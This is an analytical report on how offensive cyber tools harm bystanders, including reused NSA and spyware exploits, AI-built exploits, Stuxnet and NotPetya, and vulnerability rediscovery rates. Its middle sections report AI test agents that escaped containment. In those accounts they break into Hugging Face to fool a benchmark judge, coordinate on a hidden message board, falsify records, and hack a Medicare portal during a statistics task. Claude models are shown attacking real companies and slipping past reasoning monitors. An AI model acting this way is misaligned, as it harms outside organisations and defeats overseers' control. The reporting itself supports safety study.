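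Experts had long discussed this kind of reuse in theory. Symantec said in a press release, published by Scoop as *Buckeye group used Equation Group tools pre-Shadow Brokers*, that this was the first real case it had seen.

### The EpMe clone

A second case has firmer evidence of copying. In March 2017 Microsoft patched a Windows flaw after the American defence contractor Lockheed Martin caught somebody exploiting it. Microsoft attributed the exploit to APT31, a Chinese group. *The Story of Jian* (Itkin and Cohen, 2021), a study for Check Point, showed that the exploit, which it calls Jian, was a copy of EpMe, an NSA exploit that existed by 2013. EpMe runs on the victim's own machine, because it gives full control to an intruder who already has a foothold there.

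Two groups can find the same flaw independently, so a shared flaw is weak evidence of copying. Itkin and Cohen compared details that don't affect whether the exploit works. Both programs arrange the same fake objects at the same positions in memory, call their window "h", and name a print job with the same two characters, which make no sense together in Chinese, Japanese or Korean. When Itkin and Cohen rebuilt EpMe with different names, it still worked. They found no sign of a third program that both groups could have copied, though in principle one could exist.

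The leftovers in Jian also show who copied whom:

- NSA exploits had used the window name "h" since 2008.
- Jian contains code for Windows 2000, which never had the flaw. EpMe shared that code with a related NSA exploit that did work on Windows 2000, and APT31 had no known use for it.
- A message inside Jian describes the flaw as an "overflow", which it is not. APT31's programmers apparently did not fully understand what they had.

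The earliest compilation date in Jian is 27 October 2014, almost two and a half years before the Shadow Brokers published EpMe. Such dates can be faked, but others in the file fit the same period. The link to China rests on Microsoft's attribution and on the exploit's unusual software wrapper, which the researchers had found only in malware from Chinese-linked groups.

APT31 must have had the actual files, because Jian draws on both the 32-bit and 64-bit versions of EpMe. It may have saved them during an NSA operation against a Chinese target, or on a third party's network that it was also watching. It may also have broken into the NSA's attack servers, which would make this a theft rather than a consequence of using the tool. There may have been an American victim, since Lockheed Martin had a part in the discovery, but nobody has named one. If there was one, it was attacked through a flaw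 that the NSA had known about for years.

### Spyware exploits in other hands

Commercial exploits have also spread to other attackers. Between November 2023 and July 2024, hackers planted code on Mongolian government websites that attacked visitors' phones. Lecigne (2024), in *State-backed attackers and commercial surveillance vendors repeatedly use the same exploits*, attributed the campaign with moderate confidence to APT29, a group backed by the Russian government. One piece of evidence was that the code for stealing login cookies was the same as code Google had seen in a suspected APT29 campaign in 2021.

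The exploits resembled those of two spyware vendors. The iPhone exploit triggered its flaw in exactly the same way as one Intellexa had used two months earlier, which Lecigne took as a strong sign that both came from the same authors or supplier. That sounds more like a sale or a theft than a reconstruction. For Android phones, the hackers adapted an exploit that NSO Group was using in May 2024. Their version worked on only three releases of the Chrome browser, while NSO's covered releases 107 to 124. A rebuild from a captured attack would fit this case better, but Google does not know how the hackers got either exploit. Lawfare's *Using Exploits to Steal Exploits Is as Old as Time* raises the possibility that they hacked someone who had them.

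The criminals in China who obtained Coruna, an iPhone exploit kit, probably did not copy it from an attack on a victim's phone. Its exploits form five complete chains for different versions of iOS, and a phone receives only those that suit it, so a single victim could not have recorded the whole kit. The criminals had all of it, and on one site they deployed a debug version that still showed the developers' internal code names. Google Threat Intelligence Group sees signs of an active market in "second hand" exploits.

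Coruna shows how wide use makes a tool easier to capture. Its first users sent it to selected people, and Google captured only parts of it. Criminals later put it on a very large number of fake financial websites and attacked iPhone users in any location, and Google then collected a few hundred samples covering all five exploit chains.

Who built the kit is in dispute. Google names no maker, while *Coruna Exploit* (2026), a briefing from the phone security firm iVerify, states without qualification that the United States built it and that someone leaked or stole it and resold it. The code has extensive notes in native English, and two of its exploits use flaws also used in Operation Triangulation, an iPhone spying campaign that the security firm Kaspersky uncovered in 2023. This is weak evidence of American origin, since English speakers work for many vendors and a different developer could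 have reused the two flaws once they were known. The former employees who told TechCrunch that Trenchant had built at least part of the kit are a more direct source, but they are anonymous.

### How perishable are exploits?

Max Smeets, who studies cyber conflict, and others have argued that cyber weapons are perishable and that using them takes skill and infrastructure. On this view, a captured exploit is worth much less than a captured missile. A patch can make the exploit useless at any time, and whoever obtains it still needs people who can adapt it, servers to run it from and an implant to deliver.

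There is good evidence that skill affects how well a group can use a copied tool. DarkSword, a second iPhone exploit chain that several groups have shared since November 2025, came with different exploits for different versions of Apple's software. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that one group, which was attacking users in Saudi Arabia, had set up its website so badly that it sent the same exploit to every phone, whatever version the phone was running. PARS Defense's customers had the same exploits and a set-up that sent each phone the right one.

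But a copier can get by with a fairly poor understanding. APT31's programmers misdescribed the flaw and left dead code in place, and their exploit still worked. The record on perishability is also less comforting than the argument suggests:

| Original exploit | Later user | Known use before a patch existed | Known use after the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA's EternalRomance | Buckeye, then possibly others | March 2016 to March 2017 | To at least September 2018 |
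| NSA's EpMe | APT31 | 2015 at the latest, to early 2017 | None reported |
| Intellexa's iPhone exploit | Suspected APT29 | None | November 2023 to February 2024 |
| NSO Group's Chrome exploit | Suspected APT29 | None | July 2024 |
| Coruna's exploit for iOS 17.2 | Suspected Russian spies, then criminals | None reported | Summer to end of 2025 |

After a patch is released, spies who need one particular official's phone may no longer be able to break into it, but someone who attacks every visitor to a website can still compromise those who have not updated.

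How long an exploit keeps working before it is patched depends mostly on who discovers it. After Lockheed Martin reported Jian to Microsoft, the exploit was useless on updated machines within months at most. APT31 had discovered EpMe years earlier and told nobody, because it wanted to use the flaw too. Discovery by another attacker in this way does not make an exploit perish, so Smeets's argument works best where defenders make the discovery.

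Some parts of a tool also remain useful after the flaws it exploits are fixed. Coruna includes reusable code for getting past Apple's defences, and Google Threat Intelligence Group warns that the groups that now have this code can combine it with newly found flaws.

### How AI lowers the cost of reuse

AI models can now supply much of the skill and labour in that argument. *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) describes several operations that Anthropic says it disrupted. In one, a hacker whose behaviour resembled that of Russian state spies had AI agents check whether security products were detecting his malware. When one did, the agents rewrote the malware until the product no longer detected it. Such rewriting used to take a programmer days or weeks, which was a large part of what made tools perishable.

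In another, two undergraduates in China had Claude search for flaws around the clock, with a lead agent dividing the work among others. One of their set-ups produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in network equipment in a month, though Otto does not report how many of them worked. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported a working zero-day exploit that it believed a criminal had developed with AI and was planning to use on a large scale.

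Other intruders take their AI tools from defenders. Companies hire penetration testers to attack their networks with permission and report the weak points. Programmers have begun to publish AI frameworks that automate this work. A testing tool must do what an attacker does, so it works just as well without permission. Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) warns that such frameworks can link scouting, testing for flaws and follow-up steps, so attackers need less skill.

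The ARTEX framework became public in July 2026, according to Marchive's *Test d’intrusion* (2026). By 30 October, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) was advising companies on how to deal with intruders who used ARTEX and similar frameworks. An attacker used another framework, CAIRN, during an intrusion in the US aerospace sector. A customised version of a third, PentAGI, scanned a wide range of organisations in Asia for flaws between late August and early October.

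A publisher cannot take such a tool back. *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the security company ThreatBook withdrew the open-source version of its framework, CyberStrikeAI, after hackers had used it to automate attacks, but that other people's copies are still online. The attackers in these cases did not have to capture or reconstruct anything, and they harmed bystanders with tools whose makers meant them for defence.

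For now, the frameworks leave many traces when they run without restrictions, which makes them easier to detect, according to *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026). This helps organisations that monitor their systems.

### Exploits built from patches

An attacker who has not captured an exploit can build one by working backwards from the vendor's patch. This used to take so much time and expertise that many patched flaws were never attacked.

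In November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a system that develops exploits and attacks targets by itself. Google's researchers had found the system, which they call exploit_agent, on a server that its operator had left exposed. It uses several AI models, some commercial and some running on the operator's own machines. Whenever developers patch a popular web application, it compares the code before and after, infers the flaw, writes an exploit and runs it against targets. Riley points out that two months earlier Google had said it had not seen a fully autonomous attack system in real use.

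The server also held data from victims, mostly French media, entertainment and education websites, so at least some intrusions had succeeded. Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had breached, according to *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026). There is little evidence about the operator. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) explains that the description "Russian-speaking" is based on comments in the code, including an instruction on where to enter access keys. The comments reveal the language of whoever wrote them, and Google has named no group or state.

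Google thinks attackers may get more from patched flaws than from hunting for zero-days, because a patch gives an AI model a small amount of code to study. Its chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, told Matthews that attackers still mostly go after known, unfixed problems, but much faster and on a larger scale. Even so, Google counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025.

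Two flaws in PaperCut, a program for managing printers, show how quickly others can reproduce an exploit. Attackers were exploiting the flaws as zero-days in late August. Once the flaws became public, security researchers used language models to produce their own working exploits within a day. Four days after disclosure, a campaign that probably also relied on language models hit hundreds of organisations, and in one of them the intruder took control of the whole network within minutes. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, which examines the tooling of a campaign with more than 500 target systems, found nothing new in the exploit technique. AI mainly reduced the human effort needed to write and debug the exploit and keep track of the targets.

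On 21 October, vendors patched two flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Within days, people published hundreds of supposed exploits. Most of them did not work, and AI had probably written many of them, according to Otto. But an attacker who tests each attempt automatically, as exploit_agent does by running it, can tolerate many failures.

This makes disclosure more awkward than it used to be. Telling the vendor leads to a patch, which attackers can use to find the flaw. People who update at once are safer, but those who take a month may be in more danger than before. The first large wave of EternalBlue attacks came 38 days after the patch, compared with four days for PaperCut. The two cases are not strictly comparable, because some attackers already had a PaperCut exploit. Still, an English hospital that needed two months to install a patch in 2017 would have very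 little chance of doing so before an attack today.

This does not mean that governments should keep more flaws secret. Keeping a flaw secret hides it from people who study patches, but it leaves every user exposed to anyone who has already captured the exploit, and users can do nothing about it. Buckeye had about a year to take advantage of that exposure, and APT31 had roughly two.

Each time an agency uses an exploit, the case for disclosing it also grows stronger. An exploit that has never left the agency's network can reach others only through theft, a leak or rediscovery. Once operators have used it against a capable rival, that rival may have a copy and will not announce it. By then the agency has gained some of the intelligence it wanted, so the exploits it has used most are often the ones it loses least by disclosing.

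## Worms and AI agents that went beyond their targets

Offensive tools can also harm outsiders when nobody has stolen, sold or copied them. A *worm*, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next, keeps spreading after release, and its makers can restrain it only through rules they wrote into it beforehand. An AI agent usually stays on its builder's servers, but it chooses its own steps. In 2026 several agents broke into organisations that their builders had never intended to target.

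### Stuxnet

Stuxnet damaged centrifuges at Natanz, an Iranian plant that enriches uranium. A Belarusian security firm discovered the worm in June 2010. Press reports citing unnamed officials attribute it to the United States and Israel, but neither government has officially admitted building it.

The computers that controlled the centrifuges had no internet connection, so the worm had to spread through USB sticks and local networks until somebody carried it inside. Spreading this way also took it to computers that were not its target. By late September 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60 per cent of them in Iran and most of the rest in Indonesia and India.

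The worm did very little damage to the 40,000 or so machines it infected outside Iran, because its destructive code ran only after a series of checks. It looked for Siemens software that programs industrial controllers, then for particular controller models, and then for at least 33 frequency converters (devices that set the speed of a motor) from either of two manufacturers, one Iranian and one Finnish. The converters also had to be running at between 807 and 1,210 hertz. Hardly any plant other than Natanz would have met all these conditions. Siemens said at the time that the worm had reached more than a dozen of its customers' plants without disrupting production.

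Stuxnet's makers put much looser limits on its spread. A copy on a USB stick would infect at most three computers, and every copy would stop spreading on 24 June 2012, two years after the worm's discovery. Bystanders still had to clean their machines, and criminals copied one of its Windows exploits within weeks. Stuxnet therefore caused some blowback, but its makers had kept the destructive part away from nearly everyone outside the target.

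### NotPetya

On 27 June 2017 the NotPetya worm began disabling computers in Ukraine, and within hours it had reached companies around the world. It displayed a ransom demand, but victims who paid could not recover their files. The United States later charged six Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. Russia denies responsibility.

The attackers had broken into the maker of M.E.Doc, a program that Ukrainian companies use to file their taxes, and hidden a back door in its updates. This gave them a way into almost any firm that paid tax in Ukraine, including the local offices of multinationals. From there the worm spread through each company's internal network. It used the leaked NSA exploits EternalBlue and EternalRomance on machines without Microsoft's March patch, and passwords collected from infected computers on machines that had been patched.

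No reliable count exists of how many machines NotPetya infected by each method. The patch had been available for 105 days, and WannaCry had given everyone good reason to install it, so stolen passwords probably accounted for much of the spread at well-run companies. Attacking one unpatched machine could also yield an administrator's password that opened hundreds of patched ones. WannaCry could hardly have spread without EternalBlue, whereas NotPetya would still have had its starting point in Ukraine and could have spread far using only stolen passwords. The NSA therefore bears less responsibility for NotPetya than for WannaCry, although NotPetya did more damage.

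A White House assessment put the total damage at more than $10 billion. The largest losses companies reported were about $870 million at the drug maker Merck, $400 million at FedEx, $384 million at the building materials firm Saint-Gobain and up to $300 million at the shipping line Maersk. These add up to less than $2 billion, so the White House figure depends heavily on estimates of other victims' losses.

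The worm also hit Russian companies, including the state oil company Rosneft and the steelmaker Evraz. If Russian military intelligence built the worm, this was blowback in the strictest sense. Rosneft said it switched to a backup system and kept producing oil.

The attackers could have avoided some of the damage outside Ukraine. ESET, a Slovak security firm, found that the back door in M.E.Doc collected each company's Ukrainian registration number, so the attackers could tell whose computers they had entered. The worm did not check a victim's country or identity. Some analysts suspect that the attackers wanted to punish foreign firms for doing business in Ukraine, in which case part of the worldwide damage was deliberate. That motive does not easily explain why the worm also hit Rosneft, Russia's state-controlled oil company.

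### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model it did not plan to release, could exploit known flaws. It used the ExploitGym benchmark and had turned off the filters that block hacking in its public products. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, cut off from the internet, but the containment failed. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

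According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, gained administrator-level control of one computer cluster and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into one other outside service and OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI's customers lost no data.

The attack arose because some of the flaws that agents are given to exploit in ExploitGym cannot be exploited, and it is hard to tell in advance which ones. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents that started looking for a way to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the secret strings that count as proof of success.

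However, the agents had also read in the benchmark's paper that an AI judge checks whether each agent used the right flaw. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked so they could fool the judge. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched that check on. Many of the agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task, but joined in anyway.

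(OpenAI's first statement, on 21 July, had said that the agents wanted the test solutions. METR reached its different conclusion after reading far more of the agents' messages.)

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Roughly 1,200 of them found an improvised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 took part in the attack. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that the agent that created the board handed its work to a successor with a larger computing budget, which then assigned jobs to others. METR estimated that this successor issued about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some agents risked their own scores to run experiments whose results would help the others.

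The agents also looked for ways to falsify records of their actions. METR found small-scale falsification in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated.

### Three missed warnings

OpenAI's staff noticed signs of trouble on three occasions before the break-in:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent in training, stuck on a task that needs the internet, tries to get access and fails |
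| 12–13 May | Agents begin leaving notes for one another, which grow into a message board |
| About 26 May | Agents reach the internet; an internal team notices this and the message board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken over an internal service, and shut it down |
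| 7 July | Cyber tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents create a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by an unknown attacker |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

The company had the important facts but had not put them together. The staff who responded to the alert on 27 June knew that agents were using a message board. The leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the message board's significance when they dealt with the outage a week later. They treated the outage as a security problem in one piece of software, fixed that, and let the tests resume two days later. Within another day, agents found a new way to communicate.

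The delay may also have worsened the model's behavior. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when agents had a message board and unintended internet access, and this model's agents created the new board on 8 July. OpenAI does not say that the training taught them to look for one, but it seems reasonable to suspect that it did.

### The victim's investigation

Hugging Face investigated the attack without knowing who was responsible. It first tried to analyze its logs with leading commercial AI models, according to *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026). This meant submitting large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an *open-weight* model (one whose weights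 anyone can download), which it ran on its own machines.

The attacking agents ran without OpenAI's filters, while filters blocked their victim's requests for help investigating the attack. Those filters worked roughly as designed, since a criminal could also claim to be investigating an attack. But a developer that turns off its own safeguards for testing and leaves them on for everyone else gives any accidental attack an advantage over its victims.

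### What the outside review could establish

OpenAI invited METR to examine the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at the company. They had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and delegated much of the reading to AI agents that they called "often-unreliable". Jackson and Ford (2026) point out in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that one of the models doing this reading was GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack.

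OpenAI set the scope of the review, which covered 26 June to 13 July and excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's infrastructure and the company's own response. The reviewers had no access to the research model that had powered 95 per cent of the agents. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important without the report noting it. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It acknowledged that in some editing decisions it had weighed the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting reviewers.

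The counts of 1,200 and 700 agents are probably about right, since they are based on a large collection of the agents' own messages. The explanation of why the agents acted as they did is less certain. Greenblatt said that the team's understanding changed greatly on its last visit, when it received much fuller data, and another visit might have changed it again. OpenAI is the only source for the missed warnings in May, but a company has little reason to invent failures that make it look careless.

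### The Medicare statistics portal

While OpenAI's staff overlooked the message board, another of the company's agents entered an Australian government website. OpenAI had asked it to find out how much the government spent on particular medicines in the state of Victoria. After failing to get non-public data from another agency, the agent turned to a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

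Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the access to 18 June, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*. Australian documents give the early morning of 19 June, when it was still 18 June in California. OpenAI notified Services Australia, which runs the portal, on 10 September, 84 days after the date Albanese gave.

Emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament show how part of the delay occurred. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of past agent runs, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The company therefore knew about the incident for at least 29 days before it told anyone in Australia. It then emailed an address for tip-offs from the public, where nobody noticed the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office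 learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived.

OpenAI's account also changed. In its email of 10 September, the company reported no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. On 28 September, it said that the agent had run commands, written files and retrieved internal files, aggregate statistics and credentials, according to *"Rogue" AI Isn't Going Anywhere* (Uren, 2026). OpenAI has not withdrawn its statement about patient records.

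Between those two accounts, several security researchers questioned whether the agent had hacked anything. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) examined archived copies of the website and found that its own code sent visitors to an entrance that needed no login. The internal file names Albanese had mentioned may have been visible to anyone, and the files "written" to the server may have been charts that the portal drew for every visitor. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said it was unclear whether this was a hack in the normal sense.

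The archived code explains how the agent could have got in without a password, but not how it could have retrieved credentials and run commands on the server, as OpenAI later described. Ordinary visitors to a statistics page do neither. Services Australia's team also confirmed on 15 September that the portal had a vulnerability. Most likely, the agent got in through access that was open to the public and then did things that access was not meant to allow. The agent's activity logs would settle the question, but neither side had released them as of 25 September.

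Evidence from other websites makes an innocent explanation harder to accept. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, found that agents it linked to OpenAI had used recognised attack techniques in May and June while looking for ordinary information. The targets were the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a digital library at the University of New Mexico and a public data site called Data USA. OpenAI said that much of this activity overlapped with cases it was already investigating, and that its review would take months.

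In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the access and for its handling of the incident. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, repeated the apology before an Australian parliamentary committee in October. The government has set up a taskforce and plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

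### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into three real organisations. In each test the model had to find a secret on a fictional company's computers. The instructions said it had no internet access, but it did because of a misconfiguration by Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the tests.

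The three models behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of customer or other production data. In all four runs the model recognised that the company was real and carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package on a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of them at a security company, whose infrastructure the model then entered.
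- An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the company was real.

None of the organisations had reported an intrusion, and the two that Anthropic could reach had not noticed one. Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. The models had been told they were in a simulation, and their task was to attack outside systems.

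Anthropic later withdrew much of that reading. In August it found a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its original search had missed and which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious. (The UK's AI Security Institute has separately reported an incident in its own testing of Mythos 5.)

Anthropic also tested how much of the model's behavior the false instructions explained. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the original run and edited what it saw so that its environment looked more obviously real. The model acknowledged more readily that it might cause harm, but it behaved much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model, shown the same outputs without the history of the run, were much more likely to conclude that the outputs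 came from a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue with the task.

The research model's good behaviour was partly luck. When Anthropic reran that test from partway through, the model kept attacking on most attempts. Opus 4.7 responded better to clues that nobody had authorised the attack, and attacked far less often when the researchers added them.

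In a simulated replica of the misconfigured test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after writing that the environment was simulated, which was true, so the 30 per cent may overstate how often they would harm a real company. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents with much wider access than it had at OpenAI.

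### How agents differ from worms

| Case | Intended target | What it reached | What limited or ended the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | Centrifuges at Natanz | About 100,000 computers | Checks in the worm's code |
| NotPetya | Organisations in Ukraine | Companies worldwide, some of them Russian | Victims disconnecting their networks |
| OpenAI's test agents | Programs in a benchmark | Hugging Face, another service and OpenAI itself | Many runs ended on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish |
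| Claude Mythos 5 | A fictional company | 15 real systems | The registry's security system removed the package |
| Anthropic's research model | A fictional company | One real company | The model stopped |

A worm follows fixed rules, so its makers have written everything it can do, even though they may not foresee which computers it will reach. Analysts who took Stuxnet apart could list the conditions under which it would do damage, and they could have done so before its release if they had had the code.

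Engineers don't write out an agent's steps in advance. Nobody at OpenAI programmed an agent to appoint a successor, falsify its records or attack Hugging Face, and nobody could have found these plans by reading the model's weights. At best, a model's builder can run it many times and count how often it misbehaves, as Anthropic did. That count is useful only if the test resembles the situation that later arises. Anthropic had never run a hacking exercise in which some signs suggested the systems were real, others suggested they were simulated, and the model could not reach its assigned target.

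The Medicare agent was looking up statistics, and it exceeded that task by turning to hacking when the ordinary way of getting them failed. The worms that have caused blowback were attack tools from the start, so their makers knew they had to be careful with them. A builder that applies strict controls only to hacking tests will miss cases like the Medicare one, where the agent starts on an ordinary task.

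Agents have some advantages over worms. NotPetya could not detect that it had reached a Russian oil company, whereas a model can use new information and stop, as Anthropic's research model did. NotPetya's makers also could not recall it, but the agents in these cases ran on their builders' computers, so OpenAI could have ended the attack on Hugging Face at any time if it had known about it.

But an agent's intrusion can be much harder to notice. NotPetya's victims knew within minutes because their screens went dark. Services Australia and the organisations that Anthropic could reach learned of the intrusions by email. Most known cases therefore come from companies searching their own records, and there are probably others at companies that have not looked.

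So far the worms have done far more damage. No reported harm from an unintended agent intrusion comes anywhere near NotPetya's billions, and most of the agents took information without destroying anything. (Opus 4.7 did delete some of its victim's records.)

### Ordinary lapses or a new hazard?

Many security professionals think that the companies failed to take well-known precautions. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) quotes several of them. Matt Hartman, formerly a senior official at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, says that companies can monitor agents, restrict their permissions and detect unusual behaviour, though this makes the agents somewhat slower and less capable. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne takes the break-ins seriously but objects to using them to support predictions of an AI apocalypse. Uren finds each incident "pretty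 unsurprising" based on the published details.

Much of the record supports the view that these incidents came from poor security rather than a new kind of threat. OpenAI's staff saw the warnings and let the tests continue. Anthropic and Irregular failed to check whether a supposedly sealed environment was sealed, and Anthropic itself believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four of its incidents. Anthropic's current blocking monitors reliably catch this behaviour.

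The usual precautions may not be enough in future. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI took the standard steps of shutting down the compromised service, fixing the vulnerability and tightening the rules. Those steps work against an intruder who has to start again from outside, but OpenAI kept launching new agents inside the same environment. These agents had the same goal and were very persistent, and they got past the new defences within days.

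Some of Anthropic's monitors read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. When the company tried them on the Mythos 5 transcript, they missed the attack because the model had repeatedly written that everything was simulated, and the monitors, like the model, classified it that way.

The incidents are weak evidence for the more dramatic warnings. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one at Hugging Face could build a network of hijacked computers able to take over the entire internet. Ciaran Martin replied that this was "not a credible warning", because Amodei did not explain how such a network would work, survive or escape the police. The agents in the published cases pursued their assigned tasks, even if badly, and none is known to have kept running outside its builder's control.

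Ordinary controls would probably have prevented each of the known break-ins, but more activities now need those controls. They include trying out a hacking tool on a benchmark of fictional companies, which used to be about the safest place to do it, and requesting spending figures, which was not a security matter at all.

The builders' ability to shut an agent down also depends on where the model runs. Matt Tait, who once worked for the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, says there is "zero chance" of Anthropic's best models copying themselves and running in the wild, because they need machines that exist almost only in data centres. Uren expects the same risks soon from open-weight models, which users can run wherever they choose. If one of these models breaks into a statistics portal, there may be no company with the records to discover the break-in or the ability to shut the model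 down.

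## How long a retained vulnerability stays secret

An agency that keeps a software flaw secret is betting that nobody else will find it soon. Suppose the flaw is in a photo viewer used by hospitals in the agency's own country. If criminals find it next month, the agency will have gained a few weeks of spying and left those hospitals open to an attack that a patch could have stopped. The secret won't have harmed the hospitals if nobody else finds the flaw for ten years and the exploit doesn't leak during that time.

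Much of the argument over retention therefore depends on what share of one party's secret flaws others find each year. If that share is low enough and flaws last long enough, officials acting in good faith would rarely vote to disclose anything, according to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* (the VEP is the US government's procedure for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret). Trey Herr, then a researcher at Harvard, told CyberScoop that if the share is high, agencies should keep fewer flaws or examine them more aggressively.

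Two 2017 papers estimated how often a second party independently discovers the same vulnerability. "Zero Days, Thousands of Nights" put the rate at about 6 per cent a year, and "Taking Stock" put it at 15 to 20 per cent. A later revision of "Taking Stock" changed its figure, and the remaining gap between the two estimates is smaller than it looks.

### The RAND study

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Ablon and Bogart of RAND, an American policy research organisation, used the records of a private stockpile of exploits. Outsiders almost never see such records. They came from a group that finds flaws and writes exploits, which Ablon and Bogart call BUSBY to protect its identity. Some of its researchers had worked for governments, and governments use many of its products. The data cover 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016 and leave out another 20 to 30 that were too sensitive to share.

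Ablon and Bogart worked out what had become of the flaw behind each exploit by March 2016:

| Status of the flaw | Exploits |
|---|---|
| Still secret, in software that the vendor maintains | 66 |
| Still secret, in software that the vendor has abandoned | 13 |
| Found by others, who prompted a patch or security advisory | 69 |
| Found by others, who discussed it in public without an advisory | 6 |
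| Published by BUSBY itself | 8 |
| Removed by accident when programmers rewrote the code | 21 |
| Uncertain | 24 |

Others had found 75 of the 207 flaws, or 36 per cent. That share doesn't give a yearly rate, because BUSBY had held some for more than ten years and others for only a year or two. Ablon and Bogart therefore used a survival curve, a method medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. Whenever somebody else makes a flaw public, the curve drops by that flaw's share of those still secret at the same age. A flaw that was still secret in 2016 counts up to the age it had reached and then leaves the calculation.

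Ablon and Bogart were able to analyse 127 exploits. A quarter of the flaws became public within 1.5 years and half within about 5.1 years, while a quarter stayed secret for more than 9.5 years. Because many flaws were still secret, Ablon and Bogart had to extrapolate to estimate the average life. Assuming a constant risk of discovery, they got 6.9 years, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8.

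In a separate calculation, Ablon and Bogart divided the 14 years into one-year periods and worked out what percentage of the stockpile had died by the end of each, removing the dead flaws before the next. The median was 5.76 per cent, which is the other well-known figure. With 90-day periods, the median was 0.87 per cent.

They also looked for traits an agency could use to judge which flaws are safe to keep. They compared types of flaw, operating systems, kinds of exploit, and open-source software (whose code anyone can read) with closed. None of these made a statistically significant difference to how long a flaw stayed secret, but so few flaws in each category had become public that they could easily have missed a real difference.

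### The Harvard study

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, used public bug reports instead of a private stockpile. Suppose one person reports a flaw in Google's Chrome browser and another reports the same flaw before the patch comes out. The second report is a duplicate, and somebody has rediscovered the flaw. The team counted the share of serious flaws with at least one duplicate from a different finder:

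| Software | Serious flaws | With a duplicate | Rediscovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome browser | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android phone software | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox browser | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL encryption library | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These are the revised figures from October 2017. The first version, published in July, covered more than 4,300 flaws and put the rate at 15 to 20 per cent within a year, according to the security news site Naked Security. Within days Herr and Schneier (2017), in *What You See Is What You Get*, admitted two mistakes. Many of Chrome's apparent duplicates were repeat reports of the same flaw from Google's automatic testing system or from one person.

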